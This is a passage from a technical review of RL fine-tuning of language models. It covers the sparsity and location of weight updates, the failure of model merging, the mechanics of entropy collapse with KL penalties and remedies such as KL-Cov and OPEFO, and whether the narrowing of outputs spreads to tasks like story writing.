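Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, accept that rounding makes RL updates look sparse, but argue that RL also favours particular weights, which depend on the starting model. They first count changed weights more strictly than Mukherjee and colleagues, who treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Under that tolerance, a weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counted as unchanged. For some models, a tolerance close to zero gives a much higher count. In one model trained with PPO, an older RL algorithm, the share of weights counted as changed rises from 19% to 48%.

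Zhu and colleagues found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%, counting a weight as unchanged only if its bfloat16 values before and after training matched exactly. The most direct comparison is between models with similar maths scores that Huan and colleagues trained from Qwen3-14B-Base. RL with GRPO left 68.3% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 18.8%. But the SFT run's learning rate was 50 times as high, so a weight that needs 61 steps to change value under GRPO needs only one or two under SFT.

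The theory has three "gates": a KL anchor, model geometry and precision. The KL anchor keeps each RL step small. Zhu and colleagues argue that an on-policy step shifts the policy only slightly, even without a KL penalty, and that this limits how far the weights can move. For a small step,

length of the weight change ≤ √(2K/μ), approximately,

where K is KL(after‖before) for that step and μ is the lowest sensitivity of the model's outputs to any of the weight directions in the update. With K = 0.0002 and μ = 1, the weight change has a length of at most 0.02. With μ = 0.0001, the limit is 2. The bound is therefore tight only if every direction in the update has an appreciable effect on the outputs. It also applies to a single step, and in Zhu and colleagues' own run without a penalty, the KL grew steadily.

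The direction of an update depends on the geometry of the model's weights. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values, and the directions with the largest singular values are its principal directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that changing the weights along the principal directions would disturb the model most, so an update with a limited KL divergence tends to avoid them.

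The paper supports this with standard theorems about matrices. An update can't change any singular value by more than the update's spectral norm, which is the most it can stretch a unit vector. The sine of the angle by which it rotates the principal directions is at most that norm divided by the gap between the principal singular values and the rest. With a norm of 0.01 and a gap of 0.5, the rotation is at most about 1.1 degrees. But the theorems hold for any small update, including one from SFT, so they don't show that RL changes the weights in different directions than SFT does.

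The precision gate is bfloat16 rounding. In this account, rounding hides the many small changes, so only the weights that RL moves most relative to their size appear to change.

Measurements of trained models fit the theory. After RL, the singular values were nearly the same as in the starting model and the principal directions had barely rotated, while SFT changed both much more. RL also changed "principal weights", the largest entries when a matrix is rebuilt from its principal directions alone, less often than expected by chance. However, some of this evidence also comes from the models trained by Huan and colleagues, and the SFT run's higher learning rate could by itself produce larger rotations.

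A freezing experiment avoids the comparison with SFT. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths with RL, each time letting only some of the weights move, and averaged its scores on four maths benchmarks after 320 steps:

| Weights free to move | Share of weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 |
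| Random | 74% | 55.3 |

The scores are in the order the theory predicts, and that order was much the same after 500 steps. But the "non-principal or small" set beat a random set of the same size by only about one point, so the choice of weights had a modest effect on learning maths.

### Do RL runs share a footprint?

Zhu and colleagues argue that the weights RL tends to change depend on the starting model. Their main evidence is the overlap between the weights changed in different runs. They compared five RL models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on different data, in some cases with different algorithms. For one matrix in the 13th layer, they divided the number of weights changed in both runs of each pair by the number changed in at least one. The average was 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance.

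Suppose that each run changes 60% of the weights. Two unrelated runs would then both change the same 36% of the weights, and at least one of them would change 84%, which gives a ratio of 36/84 = 0.43. A ratio of 0.58 means that both runs changed the same 44% or so, which is moderately more than chance would predict. The changed weights also formed stripes along the rows and columns of the matrices, and these stripes appeared early in training and stayed in place.

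Rounding could account for much of the overlap. The chance baseline assumes that every weight is equally likely to change, but smaller weights change sooner. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 0.002 needs eight steps before its rounded value changes, and a weight of 0.2 needs about 490. Runs from the same starting model share the same small weights, so they would overlap more than the baseline even if their updates had nothing else in common. Zhu and colleagues found that RL changed small weights more often than chance.

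They object that rounding can't be the only cause, because the software adds up the updates in float32. But updates in varying directions would largely cancel out even in float32. One of their standard runs has 320 steps with four updates each, or 1,280 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001. If each update moved a weight up or down at random, the typical net movement would be √1,280 × 0.000001, or about 0.000036. A weight near 0.02 has to move 0.00006 to change its stored value, so most weights of that size would look unchanged even if RL didn't favour particular weights.

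The rotation test was designed to test whether the geometry of the starting model influences which weights RL changes. Zhu and colleagues rewrote two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what those layers compute. In an attention layer, a value matrix V produces numbers that an output matrix O then combines. For any rotation R, replacing V with RV and O with OR⁻¹ leaves the result the same, because the two rotations cancel. The researchers also reordered the attention heads in one of the layers. They then trained the altered model with RL and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the altered layers and stayed high in the others.

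The result shows that the footprint depends on how the starting weights represent a function, because the function itself was unchanged. It doesn't show whether geometry or rounding is responsible. The rotation preserves both matrices' singular values but changes which individual weights are small. Reordering the heads moves their weights to new positions, so a comparison by position could miss the overlap even if RL had changed the same weights.

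### What merging reveals

*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how compatible RL updates are by merging models. The simplest method averages the weights of two models trained from the same starting model. If each RL run had made a few local changes, the merged model should keep much of what both models had learned.

Merging RL models often preserved very little of what they had gained in training. Two 7-billion-parameter RL models scored 72.5% and 80.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Averaging their weights produced a model that scored 63.0%, below the 71.5% of the model they both started from. In contrast, merging two SFT models that scored 71.5% and 45.5% produced a model that scored 71.9%. Among smaller models, Wu and colleagues merged an RL model for maths with one for coding. The parents scored 32.9% and 36.6% on the coding test HumanEval, and the merged model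 scored 15.2%.

Some of the scores look unreliable. The coding model scored 4.8% on the school-level GSM8K but 57.3% on the much harder MATH, so the scorer probably failed to find many of the model's GSM8K answers. Two different pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter RL models also have published scores for simple averaging that match to two decimal places on both maths benchmarks, which may be a copying error. SFT models don't always merge well. One small SFT pair scored 45.3% on MATH after averaging, below its parents' mean of 49.0%.

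Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to the direction of the updates. They found that the cosine similarity between the weight changes of two RL runs was close to zero in nearly every layer, meaning the changes were almost at right angles. They conclude that each RL run finds its own shortcut through the space of possible weights. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who describe a footprint that different runs share.

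Judging by the numbers in *Sparsity Curse*, the two groups seem to disagree more about the direction of weight changes than about their location. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, the two runs changed 14.3% and 23.3% of the weights. If the positions were unrelated, 3.3% of all weights would have changed in both runs, but 11.5% did. At nearly half of these shared positions, the runs moved the weight in opposite directions, about as often as expected by chance. Two runs can therefore change the same weights in unrelated directions, as one would expect if the size of the starting weights largely determines which ones change.

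Opposing updates don't fully explain the failed merges either. The maths and coding models moved in opposite directions on only about a tenth of the weights that both had changed, yet averaging the models lowered the coding score by more than half. Their updates must interfere in some way that a weight-by-weight comparison doesn't capture.

### Few weights can affect many behaviours

For a model with 7 billion parameters, 5% to 30% of the weights is 350 million to 2.1 billion. They are spread over nearly every matrix in every layer, so the model uses them when it writes a letter as well as when it solves an equation.

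Changing only a few weights doesn't necessarily keep the effect local. Adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix changes only 0.1% of its entries, but the update has full rank and changes the output for every nonzero input. By contrast, adding 0.01 to all million entries is a rank-one update, which has no effect on inputs whose components sum to zero. Those inputs span 999 of the 1,000 dimensions.

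A high-rank update doesn't necessarily have a large effect, though. Rank counts every direction the update acts on, however slightly, and rounding errors scattered across a matrix can raise it. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates with every algorithm they tried, including SFT, so rank can't explain why RL forgets less than SFT. RL also doesn't need full-rank updates to learn. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), which Zhu and colleagues cite, found that adding a rank-one update to each frozen matrix can match ordinary RL training.

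Whether a change stays local depends on how much the changed weights affect the model's outputs on other prompts. The overlap formula sums over all the weights. Leaving most of them unchanged removes terms from the sum, but the remaining terms can still be large. For example, ten weights that each move by 0.01 can have the same effect as a hundred that each move by 0.001.

A better argument for locality is based on which weights RL changes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which altering principal weights sharply damaged reasoning. If RL avoids those weights, it could do less harm than SFT even when both change the same number of weights. Zhu and colleagues tested this on maths, so the claim that it protects old skills remains a hypothesis. In RL's Razor, measures of weight change predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did.

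None of these studies freezes or reverts the changed weights and then measures behaviour outside the training domain. Mukherjee and colleagues' restricted runs and Zhu and colleagues' freezing experiment come close, but both teams scored the results on reasoning, science or maths benchmarks and did not test refusals, instruction following or tone. Luo and colleagues' method holds back the weights that earlier tasks moved most. Its success suggests that the location of the changes matters for keeping newly learned skills, but it is weaker evidence about the habits a model had before any of this training.

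Qwen2.5-7B would suit a direct test because its instruction following clearly fell after GRPO in Fu and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could reset different groups of changed weights to their starting values, then measure maths accuracy and instruction following. If resetting one group restored instruction following and kept the gain in maths, the two changes would lie at least partly in different weights. Researchers could also run SFT with a learning rate low enough to leave as many weights unchanged as RL does. If the SFT model still forgot more than the RL model at the same level of skill on the new task, sparsity would not be the reason RL forgets less.

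## Why does reinforcement learning concentrate a model on fewer answers?

During RLVR, a model usually becomes much more certain of its answers to the training problems. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and code, without a KL penalty. They measured the average entropy of the tokens each model wrote in response to training prompts. This average fell steeply at first and then drifted towards zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

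Concentration can raise a model's accuracy on a single try while making it less likely to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Given 32 tries at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training takes one problem to 90% and the other to 0%, single-try accuracy rises from 30% to 45%, but the share of problems the model solves at least once in 32 tries (pass@32) falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say that RLVR often improves single-try accuracy while lowering pass@k.

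Entropy can also fall without the model losing any correct answers. In the earlier three-answer example, where A (0.5) and B (0.1) are correct and C (0.4) is wrong, the entropy is 0.94. Dropping C and keeping A and B at five to one lowers it to 0.45, and dropping B as well lowers it to zero. About half of the total fall therefore comes from dropping the wrong answer.

### When an update lowers entropy

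Cui and colleagues derive a formula for how one training step changes entropy. They assume a "tabular softmax" policy, in which every possible next token in every context has its own adjustable score, so an update in one context has no effect on any other. They also assume a small step, which lets them ignore all but first-order effects. In a given context,

change in entropy ≈ −Cov( log π(a), change in the score of a ),

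where the covariance runs over the possible next tokens a, weighted by their probabilities. An ordinary policy-gradient step changes each score by η·π(a)·A(a), which gives

change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov( log π(a), π(a)·A(a) ).

Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have a high advantage, and rises when unlikely tokens do. For example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.325. If only the common token earns the reward, the covariance is +0.036, and a step of size 1 lowers the entropy to 0.291. If only the rare token earns the reward, the covariance is −0.036, and the same step raises the entropy to 0.362.

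In practice, entropy mostly falls because a pretrained model is more often right when it is confident. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with strictly on-policy GRPO, the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its advantage stayed positive. It was largest early in training, when entropy was falling fastest, and was larger on easy problems than on hard ones. The test was looser than the formula because it treated a whole answer as a single action, divided its log-probability by its length, and compared the shapes of two curves.

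Later tests have had mixed results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared the formula's predictions with the entropy changes between successive checkpoints in 11 runs. The prediction had the right sign in 42 of 44 cases and explained 94% of the variation (R² = 0.937). *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy during training. It suggests the formula fails because it assumes plain gradient descent, which isn't the optimiser used in practice. The time scale may also matter, since much of the noise in single steps averages out between checkpoints. The formula therefore seems better at explaining the trend over a stretch of training than at predicting the next step.

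### Does entropy set a ceiling on accuracy?

Cui and colleagues also found a simple relation between entropy H and accuracy R on the test problems:

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and data set. The quantity exp(H) is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among, since a model that picks evenly among n tokens has exp(H) = n. On this relation, accuracy rises by a for each option the model gives up. A model that starts with an entropy of 0.25 has exp(H) = 1.28, so it can gain at most 0.28a. At zero entropy it reaches its ceiling, b − a.

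The relation fitted maths and coding runs in all four model families. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve with two free constants would probably fit them well even if neither affected the other. In a more demanding test, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. GRPO, RLOO and PRIME gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, so they concluded that the constants depend on the model and its training data but not on the algorithm.

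A later experiment contradicts that conclusion. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with two versions of GRPO. Ordinary GRPO made eight updates from each batch of answers, and the strictly on-policy version made one. Entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero in both, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps. But the on-policy version's best average score on six maths benchmarks was 50.1%, compared with 45.5% for the ordinary version. If the ceiling depended only on the model and the data, it would have been the same for both.

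The theoretical support is also narrow. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives the same relation, but only for training that approaches perfect accuracy under one particular learning-rate schedule. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, because other groups have seen different entropy patterns with other models or with off-policy data. It also applies only to runs without intervening to control entropy. When they deliberately kept entropy high, accuracy rose, and they found no link between the level of entropy and performance. The relation describes many ordinary runs well, but later work doesn't support the claim that every model must lose entropy to gain accuracy.

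### Why the common answer pulls ahead

A and B both earn the full reward, so one might expect training to keep them at five to one. Filtering out wrong answers does keep that ratio, but a policy-gradient step doesn't. The average reward is 0.6, which gives A and B an advantage of 0.4 and C an advantage of −0.6. With one score per answer and a step of size 1, each score changes by the answer's probability times its advantage:

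| Answer | Probability before | Advantage | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.20 | 0.593 |
| B (correct) | 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.04 | 0.101 |
| C (wrong) | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.24 | 0.306 |

The last column is each old probability multiplied by the exponential of its score change, then divided by the sum of these products, 1.029. The ratio of A's probability to B's has grown from 5 to about 5.9, even though the two answers are equally good. The model samples A five times as often as B, so A's score rises five times as much.

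The natural policy gradient, a different update rule, keeps the ratio between A and B fixed. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, not the scores. Cen and colleagues show in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* that, without an entropy bonus, this rule multiplies each probability by the exponential of the step size times the advantage, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A and B have the same advantage, so both grow by the same factor. After a step of size 1, the three answers have probabilities of 0.669, 0.134 and 0.197, and A is still five times as likely as B. Cui and colleagues note that language-model training rarely uses this method because it requires a lot of computation.

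RL's Razor proves that policy-gradient training finds the correct policy closest to the original model, but the proof assumes that training reweights answers by reward alone. An ordinary policy gradient also favours answers that are already common, so the result holds only approximately for it.

The drift towards A stops once C has gone, because every answer then earns the same reward and the advantages are zero. An exact policy gradient therefore makes B rarer relative to A without eliminating it. Small samples add noise, because a group of eight answers has a 43% chance of containing no B, in which case B's score doesn't change. The example doesn't show how strong the effect is in a language model, where two correct answers share weights and often share most of their tokens.

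*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure to maximising average reward, and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. In the example, A's reward becomes 2 and B's becomes 10. If the training step treats those rewards as fixed, A's score doesn't change, B's rises by 0.8 and C's falls by 0.8. Their probabilities become 0.554, 0.247 and 0.199, and further steps make A and B equally likely. The correction works here because it cancels the advantage A gets from being sampled more often.

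### What a KL penalty aims for

For a single prompt, RL with a KL penalty of strength β maximises

Σ π(y)·R(y) − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and R(y) is the reward for answer y. Cho and colleagues' safety proof used the known optimum of this objective. To derive it, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β·log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting this for R(y) turns the objective into

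β·log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π\*. The penalised objective therefore specifies a whole target distribution. The ratio between any two answers in that target is

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] · exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β ).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to argue that a lack of variety is often what the objective asks for. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one earns 1.00 while the other earns 0.99. The ratio in the target then depends on β:

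| Penalty strength β | Ratio of the better answer to the other |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | about 22,000 |

With a weak penalty, a reward difference of one hundredth is enough to nearly eliminate the second answer. A small formatting bonus or a learned reward model can create such a difference. Two methods of solving a problem can also differ in expected reward. If one succeeds 95% of the time and the other 90%, and the model can't learn to avoid the failures, the difference is 0.05. At β = 0.01, the target then multiplies the starting ratio of their probabilities by about 148.

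If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential term is 1 and their starting ratio doesn't change. A and B stay at five to one whatever the value of β, so weakening the penalty never helps the rarer answer catch up. GX-Chen and colleagues also count this as collapse, but in this case the objective preserves a concentration that the starting model already had.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, which gives rare good answers a slightly higher reward. If the reference model is five times as likely to give answer A as answer B, B's reward must be higher by β·log 5 for the two to become equally likely. That is only 0.0016 when β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.001. They report that the method increased variety without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

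Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the KL penalty matters. Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the concentration to penalising KL(trained‖starting), the usual choice, and argue for other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues find that penalising KL(starting‖trained) also tends to give a concentrated target when the penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards. They argue that the strength of the penalty and the differences in reward matter more than the penalty's direction.

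*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that, with a KL penalty, every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. It concludes that the penalty rules out mode collapse, which seems to contradict the conclusion above. But an answer that meets this condition can still be 22,000 times less likely than its rival, and a user would almost never see it.

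Cui and colleagues saw entropy collapse without any KL penalty, so the KL optimum can't be the whole explanation. Without the penalty, all policies that always answer correctly score equally on the objective, and which one the model ends up with depends on the path that training takes. In the three-answer example, that path tends towards A.

### What the remedies reveal

Attempts to prevent entropy collapse also test what causes it. One possible cause is GRPO's clipping rule, which usually limits the rise in a token's probability to 20% per round. A token at 1% reaches that limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can't reach it, since the limit would be 108%. The rule therefore limits increases for rare tokens that were rewarded, but not for common ones. A popular fix, clip-higher, raises the upper limit to 28%. Xu and colleagues found that updates blocked by the upper limit tended to be ones that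 would have raised entropy, while those blocked by the lower limit would mostly have reduced it.

Clipping can't be the root cause, though. With only one update per batch, the model being trained is the one that wrote the answers, so clipping never takes effect. Entropy collapsed just as quickly in Xu and colleagues' strictly on-policy run.

Cui and colleagues instead limited the updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, covariance averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 3.1 across the top 0.2%. The top half averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. The upward and downward effects on entropy therefore mostly cancel out, and the small remainder causes the collapse. The top 0.2% of tokens contribute about 0.006 to the overall average, roughly twice the 0.003 that remains after cancellation, so limiting the updates on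 these few tokens can greatly change how entropy develops during training.

Their two methods act on very few tokens. Clip-Cov removes a random 0.02% of tokens from the update, all with unusually high covariance. KL-Cov adds a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance (the top 0.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% in the 32-billion one). With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as with ordinary GRPO after the latter had levelled off. Over seven maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 45.2% with GRPO, 46.5% with clip-higher, 50.6% with Clip-Cov and 51.6% with KL-Cov. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 39.1%, 39.8%, 41.7% and 41.1%. (These are plain means of the published scores, and the averages printed in the paper differ from them by up to 1.3 points.)

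The tokens that cause this concentration may be mostly in wrong answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports that the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 99% of the positive covariance in wrong answers, but only 5% to 18% in correct ones. For one method, so many tokens tied that this "top 1%" included more than half of the tokens in wrong answers. In a wrong answer, a token has positive covariance if it was unlikely. Penalising an unlikely token shifts probability towards the most likely one, as in the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described.

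Xu and colleagues tried to balance the opposing pressures directly. Their method, On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), estimates how each sampled token's update would change entropy. Let U be the total of the predicted increases and D the total of the predicted decreases. OPEFO multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, with

λ = (D − U)/(D + U).

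If D is 3 and U is 1, λ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. The method adds no reward for entropy itself. In their tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B it kept entropy steady and had the highest scores:

| Method | Average on six maths benchmarks | Pass@64 on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.5 | 65.6 |
| GRPO, strictly on-policy | 50.1 | 66.5 |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8 | 54.9 |
| Clip-higher | 49.8 | 63.3 |
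| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 64.7 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 | 65.5 |
| OPEFO | 52.4 | 68.4 |

Switching to one update per batch accounts for 4.6 of OPEFO's 6.9-point gain over ordinary GRPO, and that switch did not help preserve entropy. The remaining 2.3 points are less certain, because Xu and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they report. λ also averaged only about 0.001 over training, which means the decreases exceeded the increases by about 0.2%. Fixing λ at that value gave 49.8%, no better than strictly on-policy GRPO. If OPEFO's extra gain is real, it must come from adjusting λ as the balance between increases and decreases shifts during training.

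The pass@64 column shows that more entropy doesn't guarantee more solutions. Clip-higher and the entropy bonus both kept entropy higher than GRPO did, yet solved fewer AIME problems in 64 tries. One AIME problem counts for 3.3 points, so only the entropy bonus is clearly behind GRPO. The tests also sampled each token only from the most likely options that together made up 70% of the probability, which would hide some of the variety among less likely tokens. Even so, entropy from alternative wordings or nonsense doesn't help a model find another way to solve a problem.

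*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) gives further evidence that advantages drive the change in entropy. Its method discards some sampled answers to bias the distribution of advantages, and it can make entropy follow a curve chosen in advance. This control would be hard to explain if entropy collapse were only a side effect of clipping.

### When entropy grows instead

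An entropy bonus rewards the model for being uncertain. In Cen and colleagues' analysis of the natural policy gradient, each step with a bonus raises the old probabilities to a power slightly below one before applying the rewards. With a power of 0.9, a ratio of five to one between A and B shrinks to about 4.3 to one, and repeated steps remove the common answer's advantage. But the bonus also raises the probability of every wrong answer and every meaningless token.

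Because a language model has so many possible tokens, a small change in one token's advantage can greatly change how often the best policy chooses it. Suppose one token gives a better chance of success than the other 150,000, which are all equally bad, and the entropy bonus has a weight of 0.01. The best policy under this objective chooses the good token 99.97% of the time if it improves the chance of success by 20 percentage points, but only 13% of the time if the improvement is 10 points, with the rest spread over the other tokens.

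Cui and colleagues also found that training was sensitive to the weight of the entropy bonus. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not beat the other baselines, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilised entropy, but it lowered accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' run with a weight of 0.01, entropy and answer length surged together, but only after about 400 steps. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes samples from a model after such an explosion, and the text is meaningless. In the original model, high entropy tended to occur at points where the reasoning could take a new turn, so a bonus that raises entropy everywhere adds most of it where it isn't useful.

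Entropy can also grow without an entropy bonus. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes repeated bursts of entropy in models trained by RL to act as agents, which plan and use tools over many steps. It attributes the bursts to interference between the gradients of situations that the model represents similarly. The covariance formula omits this interference because it assumes a tabular policy, which has separate scores for every context, so an update in one context can't affect another.

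## Does the narrowing reach prompts outside training?

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training that narrows its answers to maths or code prompts could also narrow its answers to others. To find out how far the narrowing spreads, researchers have to measure how varied the answers are on the training prompts, on new prompts of the same kind, and on unrelated prompts such as a request for a story.

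Most of the evidence covers training prompts and new problems of a similar kind. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training prompts at successive checkpoints and found that the answers grew more alike as training went on. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that entropy on the training set predicts entropy on unseen test sets well. Its experiments used maths and code, so the result doesn't extend to tasks such as writing letters or stories.

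### From maths problems to stories

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety on 15 tasks in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 family. It includes "RL-Zero" models, which go straight from pretraining to RLVR, some trained on only one kind of reward. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers, used a separate network to turn each answer into a vector representing its meaning, and averaged the distance between pairs of vectors. A score of 0 means all 16 answers have the same meaning.

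| Test prompts | Starting model | After maths RLVR | After code RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.154 | 0.156 |
| Geometry problems | 0.198 | 0.181 | 0.183 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.274 | 0.238 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.201 | 0.193 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.319 | 0.309 | 0.178 |
| Contested opinions (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.367 |
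| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.543 | 0.533 |

RLVR on maths reduced variety by 10% on school maths but did not change it on stories. The average reduction over all 15 tasks was about 6%, and the largest was 28%, on news summaries. Variety on news summaries fell by between 25% and 34% in all six RL-Zero models, including one trained on instruction following, so a habit specific to maths is unlikely to be the cause. RL may have made the models less likely to continue with unrelated text after finishing a summary.

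Other measurements don't support the large drop on Alpaca after code RLVR. A second code model, trained for more steps, scored 0.314, almost the same as the starting model. In the first code model, the effective number of distinct answers fell only from 2.2 to 2.1, and a measure of how often the answers contradict one another rose.

The maths RLVR in these tests was also mild, raising single-try accuracy on GSM8K only from 56% to 61%. A run that changed the model more could narrow its other answers more. In the direct evidence so far, narrow RLVR can leave the variety of stories intact and has small, uneven effects on most other prompts.

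Whether a model's output appears to narrow also depends on whether variety is measured in wording or in meaning. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) separates variety of wording from variety of approach in maths answers, and the same distinction applies to writing. For one fully post-trained Olmo model, a score for varied wording on story prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

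### How much of the loss comes before RLVR

People mostly use models that went through SFT and preference training before RLVR, and those earlier stages account for most of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues followed two such series of Olmo models. The "Think" models were trained on long reasoning examples written by two teacher models, and the "Instruct" models on broader data. The table shows how much variety changed at each stage, as a share of the pretrained model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

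| Series | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% |

The Instruct series started its SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so its 38% loss is what remained of a larger loss after retraining on more varied data. Its RLVR stage removed 37% of the pretrained model's variety on GSM8K but about 4% on stories.

Part of this loss of variety comes from the models giving fewer wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the drop remained on the maths tasks, but less than 10% remained on the coding test HumanEval. Stories cannot be filtered for correctness in this way. Although the final Think and Instruct models' stories were more alike than the pretrained model's, a judge model preferred them over 97% of the time. It preferred stories from the maths RL-Zero model and the other RL-Zero models to the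 pretrained model's only about half the time.

Reasoning at length before answering doesn't explain the loss of variety on most tasks. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning, accuracy fell on the harder tasks but variety mostly stayed low. The clear exceptions were the three summarisation tasks. On CNN/DailyMail, the final Think model's variety rose from 0.091 to 0.220, though the judge model rated its summaries much lower. On stories, by contrast, variety rose only from 0.199 to 0.245.

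Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, found the same pattern across training stages in fiction. They gave the opening of each story to four successive checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and compared the continuations with what the human author wrote. For *New Yorker* stories, the variation in style between stories was 6.0 times the human level in the pretrained model, 0.84 times after SFT, 0.49 times after DPO and 0.52 times after RLVR. A measure of how unevenly a story moves between topics fell after SFT and again after DPO, then held steady. Li and colleagues write that each stage narrows the writing, but their figures show almost no change after RLVR, the last stage.

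Neither series of checkpoints shows what RLVR would do to a model whose writing was still varied, since SFT and DPO had left so little variety to lose. The RL-Zero models fill that gap, and they kept their variety in stories. Together, the two studies make maths or code RLVR an unlikely main cause of the sameness people notice in chatbots' fiction. (The pretrained OLMo model received the bare story and the others received a chat instruction, so part of the first drop may be due to the prompt.)

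### How one format wins

Even if variety survives elsewhere, RLVR might make one habit dominant and carry it to other prompts. Training can favour a format even when the checker reads only the final number, because one format may produce correct answers more often. Suppose a model writes 70% of its solutions in prose and 30% as code, and 20% of the prose solutions and 40% of the code solutions are correct. If each round of training refits the model to only its correct answers, and each format's accuracy stays the same, the share of code rises from 30% to 46%, 63%, 77% and 87% over four rounds.

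To test this, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on a controlled mix of mathematical text and up to three sets of worked problems. TinyGSM has solutions in code, OpenMathInstruct1 has code in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language. Each set has recognisable markers, so they could tell which one an answer resembled. They then trained the models on GSM8K problems, mostly with PPO, and tracked the format of the models' answers to held-out problems.

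A 150-million-parameter model previously trained on all three sets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass over the training problems. Accuracy rose fastest during the switch. By the end of training, though, the model solved slightly fewer problems when given 64 tries at each. GRPO also led to a single format, but repeated SFT on the model's own correct answers, starting each time from the original model, caused only a mild shift.

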